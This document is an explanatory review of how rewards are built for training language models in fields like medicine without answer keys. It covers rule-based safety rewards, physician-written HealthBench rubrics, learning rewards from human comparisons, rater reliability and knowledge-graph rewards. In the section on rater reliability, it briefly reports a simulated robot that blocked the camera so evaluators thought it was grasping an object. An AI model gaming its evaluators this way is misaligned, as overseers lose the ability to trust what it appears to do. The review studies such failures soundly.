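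Suppose a user asks for malware, and the grader is certain whether each proposition is true. The weights, invented for this example, are −3 for forbidden content, +1 for refusing and −1 for judgmental language.

| Reply | Learned reward | Rules add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware | 2.0 | −3 | −1.0 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.8 | +1 − 1 | 0.8 |
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |

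The learned reward alone ranks the malware first, but adding the rules reverses the order. The polite refusal scores only 0.7 higher than the lecture, which leaves a penalty of 0.3, so fitting would make the weight on judgmental language more negative. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. On those replies, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, the next largest 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%. The method therefore needs a strong grader as well as clear rules.

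### The comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared the rules with human ratings of the same kind of behavior. Annotators who had worked under similar instructions for months collected four replies to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and the helpfulness data, then used it to train a language model with PPO. They trained a second model with the rules and a third on the helpfulness data alone. Members of the team then judged the three models' replies to 283 prompts that deserved help and 70 that deserved a refusal, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

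| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights unsafe replies and needless refusals about equally. A developer who considers unsafe replies much worse might still choose the model trained on human ratings. On unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in 0.2% of that model's replies and 4.0% of the rule-trained model's.

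The needless refusals also reflect how the team collected the ratings. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test, because only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating. The researchers inserted more refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the second result. The experiment compares the rules with one imperfect set of ratings, and better instructions to annotators might have narrowed the gap. Mu and colleagues count this in favor of rules, since a corrected rule applies to all the data at once, while faulty ratings may have to be collected again.

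Even in the winning run, human comparisons supplied the reward for helpfulness. When the researchers dropped that reward on safety prompts and used only the rules, needless refusals rose slightly. The task also suited rules unusually well, because a written policy already defined the right response to each type of request. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for tasks such as judging the quality of an essay.

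### HealthBench's physician-written criteria

No single policy covers the questions people ask about their health, so rubric writers usually work question by question. The best-known example, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of clinician-written criteria at 48,000. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

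To check the grader, OpenAI asked physicians to make the same decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, all on 34 criteria that many conversations share. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the items as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

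GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with the physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as the physicians' agreement with one another. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for the model against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, tested its graders on 52 of the original conversations, and they scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728 against one another. The larger samples suggest that a good model applies a written criterion about as consistently as another physician would.

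That is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases even with the criterion in front of them. Clearer wording would probably not help much, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same rate as in the clear cases.

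The check also did not test whether the criteria are the right ones. The physicians judged only whether an answer met a given criterion, and only for the 34 shared criteria out of the 48,000.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as the reward in GRPO training. They took about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, all with reference answers, and had language models write a rubric for each question from its answer. In one example, a 65-kilogram man has a dangerous excess of acid in his blood. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

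The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. In what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, these types carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward is:

reward = weights of the criteria met / total weight

The total weight here is 5.3. Suppose an answer recommends 150, explains why to correct only part of the deficit and warns of the risk, but doesn't show its calculation. It earns (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5.3, or 0.49. Another answer applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 at once, which earns (1.0 + 0.7)/5.3, or 0.32. The safer answer scores higher, but an answer with a dose five times too high still earns about a third of the marks, which is one sign that fixed weights have limits. Gunjal and colleagues got better results from implicit aggregation,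 in which the judge model reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, than training on the same judge's ratings without a rubric or reference answer. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because that test has an answer key, while the HealthBench answers were graded by GPT-4o-mini, the same model used as the judge in training. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, did worse than question-specific rubrics.

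Another experiment shows how much the experts contributed. The researchers trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
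| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Writing criteria before judging seems to help even without an expert, since it raised the score by eight points. Reference answers added another four. Rubrics that a model derived from those answers worked about as well as the physicians' own, although physicians had also written the criteria for the test. Experts may therefore be able to contribute good answers and leave the criteria to a model. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference answer by only 0.3 points in their table, although they write that it "significantly surpasses" that method. They didn't train a model on human ratings, so the experiment shows that rubrics improve on other uses of a model judge, but not how they compare with human raters.

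Rubrics can also work alongside rewards that check an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which using answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. A graph reward could plausibly check the answers in such a mixture, while rubrics cover what triples can't express.

### Moving the work from rating to writing

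The main objection is that a rubric only changes when a person makes the judgment. Someone still has to decide, before seeing the model's answer rather than after, that 150 is a safe dose and that recommending it matters more than showing the calculation.

Writing rubrics takes considerable human work. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) call writing them for each question tedious and mentally demanding, even for experts. Shah and colleagues had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases to evaluate a system that turns recorded consultations into notes for a patient's chart. Each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes before writing the criteria. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a model scored the best note above the worst all three times it applied the rubric. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some of the failures may have been early drafts, but nearly half the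 rubrics didn't reproduce even the clinician's easiest judgments when the model applied them.

Once a rubric works, it can score many answers without further work from the experts. Shah and colleagues selected 1,646 of the accepted rubrics and used each to score 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of the system. Clinicians would otherwise have had to read every note. Rubrics save even more work in reward training, because the model keeps producing new answers to the same questions.

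A rubric written for one question is of little use for another, however, and criteria general enough to reuse everywhere are weaker. When Dhole and Agichtein tested this with HealthBench's criteria, model judges picked the better of two answers most reliably with question-specific criteria, less reliably with criteria shared by groups of questions, and least reliably with none. OpenAI could reuse its propositions across thousands of prompts because the prompts all came under one narrow policy. Medicine offers few chances for such reuse, so broad coverage requires either experts to write a great many criteria or a model to write them.

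Models write rubrics cheaply but not yet very well by themselves. Dhole and Agichtein found that the criteria Qwen3-14B wrote without examples bore little resemblance to physicians' criteria. They improved when the model first saw physicians' rubrics for similar questions, so an expert's rubric can be of some use beyond the question it was written for. Shah and colleagues put the cost of model-written rubrics at about a thousandth of the cost of clinicians' rubrics. For later versions of their system, the rankings of notes from a model's rubric and a clinician's agreed about as closely (a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.46) as those from two clinicians' rubrics (0.38 to 0.43). For earlier versions, the clinicians had agreed more closely with one another. The change was partly because the notes had become so good that there was little left to rank. The task was also to record a consultation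 faithfully, which requires less medical judgment than choosing a treatment.

The other reply to the objection is that anyone can read a rubric and correct it. A rater's fondness for US hotline numbers may go unnoticed in thousands of ratings, but it would be easy to spot in a written rule. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems summarize clinical evidence, provides a small example. Its author ran every criterion on an empty answer, which should meet none of them. On 14 of 30 items, the judge mistook the empty answer for a refusal and applied a penalty. The author reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal, and the final check found no such errors.

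### What inspection has found

Audits of expert-written rubrics have found many apparent faults. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five language models examine the 1,135 physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional, a sequel based on clinicians' own conversations. A majority of the models flagged 56% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 89% of the conversations as lacking a criterion that the question required. These figures are weak evidence, because the models rarely agreed on which criteria were at fault and no clinician checked their judgments.

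Dixit and Hosseini's experiment with bundled criteria is more solid. Many criteria give full marks for "at least one of the following", so an answer that meets one item scores the same as one that meets them all. Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separately scored items and graded the same answers again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points on the affected conversations, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. Bundling may matter little for comparing models but more for training them, because a model gains nothing under bundled criteria by meeting a second item.

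Rubrics can also give criteria the wrong weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks gave more weight to the less essential criteria. However, a language model playing expert personas judged which criteria were essential.

Missing criteria are the more serious problem, because the rubric's author never thought of the errors they would catch. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model-written answers to medical questions, planted one error in each and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. In their opening illustration, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scores the same as the safe original. Across three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the chance that the original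 outscored the altered version, with ties counted as half, was 0.599, only modestly above the 0.5 expected by chance. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, it was close to 0.5.

Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed most strongly about wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. A rubric could catch these only if its author had written down the particular number that later turned out wrong. Gunjal and colleagues may have met the same difficulty in training, where removing the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics did not change the result. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires foreseeing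 how a model will fail.

A physician who reads the whole answer can notice errors that no one foresaw, which is an advantage over a rubric. Farrow and colleagues didn't measure the size of this advantage. Their reviewers assessed how serious the errors were, but nobody tested how many a physician would notice while grading.

Farrow and colleagues tested two remedies. Adding a criterion for each known type of error caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it also led the grader to reject genuine studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second remedy was to split each answer into claims and search for evidence on each claim. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given a tie, this caught the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and without an independent check it is unclear how many of those flags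 were false alarms. Farrow and colleagues think a more reliable source than a general search would help, and suggest a curated collection of clinical texts.

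## The case for learning the reward from people

A physician who reads a whole answer may object to an error that no rubric author foresaw. More generally, people who want to keep human judgment in training argue that experts can recognise good answers they couldn't have specified in advance, and that nobody has fully written down what experts recognise. If so, a graph or rubric built from written knowledge will always leave something out, and developers could capture the rest only by learning the reward from experts' verdicts on particular answers.

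### Recognising what is hard to specify

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made an early and influential case for using human judgments to train systems on tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Their experiments used simulated robots and video games. In one, a person taught a simulated robot to backflip by watching pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choosing the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip repeatedly and land upright.

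The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick, a formula that combined backward rotation, height and other measurements. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the resulting robot flipped, but much less elegantly. The comparison was informal, since the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the elegance.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, describe a similar gap between a programmed score and human judgment. Five volunteers compared animations of a robot arm opening a window, each labeled with its programmed score. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers chose the lower-scoring movement because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues don't report how common these choices were.

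An engineer who sees what the volunteers dislike could write a rule that penalizes clumsy movement, but only if the engineer can say what makes a movement clumsy.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that much expert knowledge can't be stated. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even have a false theory about it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explains this by distinguishing what we attend to from what we rely on. When we recognise a friend, we attend to the face and rely on hundreds of small features, most of which we couldn't list. He notes that the British police had a file of 550 facial characteristics for witnesses to choose from, and the composite picture was still only one clue among others.

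Polanyi applies the same account to medicine. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students can't use the lists until they have learned to apply them at the bedside, and diagnosticians go on to acquire knowledge they couldn't have learned from books. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he wrote that students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. He concluded that wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable", because somebody has to understand a statement and apply it. Similarly, a rubric criterion such as "explains when to go to hospital" still needs a grader who can recognise an adequate explanation.

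However, when an expert can't state how she does something, someone else may be able to. Polanyi himself gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. The rule is useless to a learner, but an engineer could build it into a machine. Polanyi also describes experiments in which people came to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables without being able to say which ones. The syllables were easy to notice once someone had identified them. He accepts that studying a skill can reveal some of its parts, though he thinks such studies are always incomplete. We therefore have to try writing down a physician's judgment to find out how much of it can be written down.

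It also doesn't follow that developers must learn from verdicts. Polanyi's students learn from examples, and a language model can too. A good answer written by a physician may convey much that the physician couldn't have put in a rule. Consistent with this, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics a model derived from reference answers worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians. Verdicts are most valuable when experts can recognise a good answer but would struggle to write one.

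### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A reward model for text is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a physician compares two answers about the diabetic patient with severe kidney failure. One confidently recommends metformin, and the other plainly recommends a safer drug. An untrained reward model gives the metformin answer 1.2 and the safer answer 0.4, so the predicted probability that the physician prefers the safer answer is:

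P = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.4 − 1.2)) = 0.31

The physician does prefer it. The standard measure of error, as Lambert sets out, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice:

loss = −ln 0.31 = 1.17

Training changes the model's parameters to reduce this loss. If the scores later reach 0.3 for metformin and 1.7 for the safer drug, the probability rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. The same parameters score every answer, so each comparison also affects the scores of answers that no physician has read. Lambert says developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because repetition makes the model fit those examples too closely.

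The formula also determines what the model learns when raters disagree. If seven physicians in ten prefer the safer answer, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they split evenly, the gap is zero.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, a single mistaken click barely changes a score gap that many earlier choices support, whereas it could otherwise force a large correction.

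They also kept collecting comparisons during training, choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed. When they collected comparisons only at the start, a system learning Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. With fresh comparisons, 700 choices were enough to teach eight simulated robotics tasks nearly as well as the true programmed reward did. Depending on the task, human choices ranged from half as efficient as error-free ones to equally efficient.

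### When experts can judge only a few answers

Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, but a specialist may need far longer to assess a treatment plan. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how far a limited number of expert judgments can go in fields without checkable answers, using a strong language model in place of the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5.

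A weaker model, the same one that was being trained, graded the answers during training. The expert periodically critiqued and scored new answers, and the researchers used this feedback to update the grader before training continued. In one version, in-context learning, they put guidance based on the critiques into the grader's prompt and updated the guidance when the expert's scores began to fall. In the other, they fine-tuned the grader on the critiques at regular intervals.

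They measured success as the share of a performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score from training on the expert's own scores − starting score)

For the stories, the full gap was 39 points on a 100-point scale, so recovering 35% meant gaining about 14 points. The table also shows how many fewer expert judgments each method used than training directly on the expert's scores did.

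| Grader used in training | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Guidance in the prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Fine-tuning worked well in both settings. Updating the prompt helped with the stories, but for the experiment plans it did no better than leaving the weaker grader unchanged.

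Most of the prompts contained a rubric that a strong model wrote after studying the expert's critiques. The rubrics recovered only about a third of the gap, as we would expect if the tacit-knowledge argument is right and written criteria leave out much of an expert's judgment. But prompts with fully worked examples of the expert's grading mostly did no better, so the weaker grader may have been bad at using a prompt.

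The expert's critiques were also more useful than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on scores alone, the stories began to get worse within 200 steps of each update. A grader trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. This is some evidence against the view that experts' scores convey knowledge they can't put into words. However, the difference may be partly because the score-only grader produced a number without first writing out its reasoning.

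We can't assume the same savings with human experts. Claude explains its judgments fluently and at length, which a busy physician may not do. Even the smallest fine-tuning run on stories started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes per critique, the first batch would take a person 500 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

Another way to save specialists' time is to add knowledge of a field to a general reward model. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) took a weighted average of the parameters of a general reward model and a language model fine-tuned for mathematics. On a benchmark of paired mathematics answers, the merged model chose the better answer 85.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% before merging. They tested the method only in mathematics and coding, and didn't use the merged model to train another model. If the method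 worked in medicine, the merged model would get a general sense of quality from human comparisons and medical knowledge from text.

### How reliable the raters are

A reward learned from people can only be as good as their judgments, and people judge what they can see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators approved because the robot appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that made depth easier to judge.

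In text, a confident tone can have a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models. A second group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors had much less effect. Agreement among workers was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect. Refusals are obvious, but finding a factual error usually requires looking something up.

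They then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They saw more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though this could partly be because better answers sound more assertive.

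The experiment used models from 2023 and raters who weren't specialists, so it doesn't show how often a confident tone would fool a cardiologist reading about heart disease. A cardiologist would know more of the facts without looking them up, but could face the same difficulty outside cardiology.

Later evidence on specialists is mostly about disagreement between them. HealthBench's physicians, for example, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every disagreement came from an independent mistake by one of the two physicians, each would be wrong about 13% of the time.

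Errors at roughly that rate can ruin training. Cao and colleagues simulated a rater who judged a robot's button-pressing perfectly, except that they reversed a fixed share of the verdicts at random. With 10% reversed, a method that learned only from the verdicts produced a robot that succeeded 16.0% of the time. With 15% reversed, the figure was 2.3%. Their own method starts from a simple written reward, based on distances between the robot's hand, the button and the target, and uses the verdicts only to correct it:

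total reward = written reward + learned correction

Its success rates were 98.8% and 46.0%. Errors may matter more or less in training a language model than in training a robot arm, but the result supports combining written knowledge with human judgments. In medicine, a graph reward could provide the starting score, and physicians' comparisons could correct its errors.

### What disagreement can mean

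Treating each disagreement as a slip assumes that there is one right verdict and that all raters are equally able to find it. Advocates of human feedback can reply that disagreement often contains information. It may show, for instance, that some raters know more about a question than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, express this by adding a reliability factor, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

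P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(score of A − score of B))

Here β depends on both the rater and the pair of answers. Suppose answer A is better by one point. A cardiologist with a β of 3 on heart questions would choose it 95% of the time, while a dermatologist with a β of 0.2 would choose it 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to the dermatologist's choices without β would learn a gap of only 0.2 points, so training would push the language model only weakly toward the better answer.

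Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea with four simulated raters, each competent in a different area. When they sent each comparison to the best-qualified rater instead of a random one, a simulated walking robot's average reward rose from 259 to 890. The average reward on a pole-balancing task rose from 396 to 756, though those results varied widely between runs. The simulation used each rater's true reliability. Developers would have to estimate it, and a physician's specialty would be a reasonable starting point.

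Disagreement can also be a sign of a problem with the question. HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often when the conversation left out context. In those cases, the best answer may be to ask for the missing facts.

Equally competent raters sometimes disagree because they value outcomes differently. For example, physicians might split evenly over the anticoagulant for the 84-year-old woman because some worry more about a stroke and others about a bleed. A standard reward model fitted to their choices would give both answers the same score, just as it would if the answers differed only in punctuation. Averaging the choices into one score loses the information that physicians are divided. To use that information, developers would have to keep the separate verdicts and record the reasons for them, or at least what each physician assumed the patient wanted.

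### What AI feedback inherits from people

A language model used as a judge has learned from text that people wrote, and often from human preferences too, so it may share some of its raters' weaknesses. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary and didn't test Llama 2 as a judge. But if human ratings teach a model to write confidently, they might also lead it to favor confident answers when it judges.

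An AI judge may also have something like tacit knowledge. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, the expert model judged from a short, open-ended prompt, and the rubrics based on its critiques captured only part of its judgment. The tacit-knowledge argument may therefore support learned judgment over written rules, whether the judge is a person or a model.

An AI judge lacks the physician's own experience with patients. Polanyi's diagnostician learned at the bedside, under a teacher, and some of what she learned may never have been written down where a model could learn it.

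A single AI judge also lacks the variety of a group of people. Ten physicians with different training will make partly different mistakes, so a majority vote can cancel some of them out. Asking one model ten times helps less. In Ye and Benton's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by four or five points out of 100. Averaging several scores would reduce that variation but wouldn't correct a false belief that affects every score.

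## Can a fixed knowledge base judge the particular case?

A reward source is sensitive to context if it scores the same answer differently when a relevant fact about the case changes. For example, it should give "Start metformin" a lower score if the patient's kidneys have failed. The score should stay the same when only an irrelevant fact changes.

Curators build a knowledge graph without knowing the particular patient, but a scoring program that finds kidney failure in the question can still look up a recorded warning about metformin. The graph behind Kansal and Jha's questions has a relation for such warnings, called "may contraindicate". Much depends on which facts about the patient the program reads.

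RLKGF's program uses the patient's symptoms, but it doesn't count the absence of a symptom against a disease, even though the patient data mark some symptoms as absent and the language model's prompt includes this information. The graph also has no entries for age or test results. For their hospital dataset, Yan and colleagues chose diseases that a doctor could diagnose through questions alone, so the experiment leaves out many cases that a test result would decide.

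Kansal and Jha's program scores an answer by comparing it with a stored letter and a stored path, without reading anything about the patient. Any sensitivity to the case therefore has to come from whoever wrote the question and its key. When they shuffled the wrong options, an irrelevant change, their trained model's accuracy fell only from 83.62% to 82.45%. They didn't test whether changing a relevant fact in a question would change the model's answer.

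### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that overrides a sound formula. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero, even though the table describes his habits correctly.

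Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such exceptions. But he argued that once a clinician has made a definite prediction, we can count how often predictions of that kind come true. Recht reports two reviews of studies that compared clinicians with formulas:

| Review | Predictions compared | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
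| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Giving clinicians the formula and letting them override it doesn't necessarily help. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians with this freedom tend to find too many exceptions. Suppose a formula answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a clinician overrides it 30 times, correcting 12 of its 20 errors. The other 18 overrides replace right answers with wrong ones, so the total falls to 74. A feeling that a patient is somehow different is a much less reliable reason to override the formula than an easily recognised exception such as a broken leg.

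Recht explains that formulas do so well in these studies because the clinician and the formula receive the same recorded data, and the researchers score both on average. Among people whose records are identical, predicting the most common outcome is right most often. If the future resembles the past, a rule that uses the known rates can hardly do worse than a person looking at the same records. A clinician can do better by knowing something the record omits, such as the broken leg, but only until somebody records it and the formula takes it into account.

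Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a few possible outcomes, and he thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended ones. RLKGF's task, choosing from a short list of diseases, is close to the first kind, and the graph by itself did well at it. But his argument was about rules based on the rates of past outcomes. RLKGF's triples record that pneumonia can cause a cough, but not how common pneumonia is or how many patients with it cough. The evidence for actuarial formulas therefore gives only limited support to using a graph, and even less when the answer is open-ended, such as a treatment plan.

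Averages can also hide the most important exceptions. If two diabetic patients in a hundred have severe kidney failure and metformin suits the rest, a reward source that always accepts metformin is right 98% of the time. Its two errors could do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

### A question about complement

Kansal and Jha open their paper with a sample question that shows how an answer built from a graph path can fit a patient badly. A 58-year-old man has had flushing and diarrhea for six months and has begun to wheeze. He has a mass in his small intestine, tumors in his liver and a high level of 5-HIAA, a breakdown product of serotonin. Together these suggest a hormone-secreting tumor that has spread. He also has swelling, and his blood is low in albumin (its main protein) and in three classes of antibody. His levels of C3 and C4, two complement proteins, are normal. The question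 asks what is most likely contributing to the shortage of antibodies:

- A: tumor in the bone marrow suppresses their production
- B: the gut leaks protein because of chronic diarrhea and "complement hyperactivation"
- C: the tumor uses up tryptophan, which impairs the cells that make antibodies
- D: antibodies bind to substances from the tumor, and the body clears them

The key gives B. The first half of that answer fits the case well, because a leaking gut would lower albumin and all three classes of antibody together and could cause the swelling. The second half, complement activation, is hard to reconcile with the case. Complement is a set of blood proteins that help destroy microbes. Strong activation tends to use up C3 and often C4, so doctors measure both. Normal levels don't rule out activation, since inflammation can raise production of both, but nothing else in the description points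 to it.

Kansal and Jha don't discuss this tension, so any explanation is a guess. "Complement hyperactivation" is part of the full name of CHAPLE disease, a rare inherited disorder that causes protein loss through the gut and usually begins in childhood. If the graph path ran through that disease, the language model that wrote the question may have carried the phrase over to a man with a tumor. It may have added the normal complement levels to rule out D, because clumps of antibody also tend to use up complement, even though normal levels also count against half of B.

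A physician taking the exam would probably still choose B, since the leaking gut explains the most. The reward for reasoning creates a bigger problem. Suppose complement hyperactivation is one of the path's four entities, and the model writes two answers that both choose B. One names all four entities and earns a path reward of 1.5, while the other omits complement and earns 1.2. With only two answers per question, even this small gap would push the model at full strength toward mentioning complement activation in a patient who shows no sign of it. An answer that mentioned it only to dismiss it would also earn the full reward. Rewriting the case to include low C3 and C4 would not change any answer's score if the path and answer key stayed the same.

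In another of Kansal and Jha's examples, the patient is a six-month-old with a large kidney mass. The question calls the mass an atypical teratoid rhabdoid tumor, a name that pathologists reserve for tumors of the brain and spinal cord. In its reasoning, the trained model mistakes the kidney mass for "a pretty aggressive brain tumor", but it chooses the option in the answer key, so the test counts its answer as correct. Physicians would have to review a random sample of the questions and answers to find out how common such mismatches are, because two examples can't show that.

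A reward can rely more on a clinician's judgment of the case. Zeng and colleagues give half the weight in their lung-disease reward to matching the reference diagnosis, a quarter to claims that the graph supports and a quarter to valid relations. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong diagnosis with perfectly supported reasoning scores 0.5, the same as a right diagnosis with no support from the graph. Every claim made for the wrong diagnosis could be true of that disease, even though the patient has a different one.

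### When many diseases fit the symptoms

Yan and colleagues publish two cases that show the limits of RLKGF. In the easier one, a patient has dizziness, ear pain and hearing loss. The graph excerpt lists three candidate diseases and links only one, an inflamed outer ear, to hearing loss. The trained model correctly gives this diagnosis.

The other patient has a cough, a blocked and runny nose, an uncomfortable throat and a fever. This time the excerpt lists eight diseases, including asthma and coronary heart disease. The model answers rhinitis, but the expert's diagnosis is pneumonia. Yan and colleagues conclude that their method still lags behind human experts when several related diseases could explain the symptoms.

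The graph may not have caused the error, however. The excerpt links pneumonia to all five symptoms and rhinitis to only four, omitting fever, although the list is abridged. The graph may therefore have scored pneumonia higher, in which case the model failed to learn what it was being rewarded for. The graph's scores for this patient would show whether that happened, but Yan and colleagues don't give them.

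The case also doesn't show that a physician would do better with the same information. A cough, a runny nose and a fever usually mean a cold. The doctor who diagnosed pneumonia may have listened to the patient's chest or seen an X-ray, but the dataset contains only symptoms and diagnoses. The deciding fact, like the broken leg, may have been missing from the record. A human rater who read only the symptom list might also have accepted rhinitis.

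### Training a model to match paths to patients

If a fixed formula uses too little of the case, a language model could process all of it and judge which of the graph's facts apply. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this with paths from UMLS in *Brittleness and Promise*. They reasoned that checking a proposed link between a patient's findings and a diagnosis should be easier than finding one in a huge graph.

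The training examples came from daily intensive care progress notes on which physicians had marked the patients' diagnoses. A program picked out the medical concepts in each note and followed links from them for up to two hops, through a version of UMLS limited to 107 relations relevant to diagnosis. It labelled a path valid if the path ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses, and invalid otherwise. This produced 27,535 examples from 326 notes.

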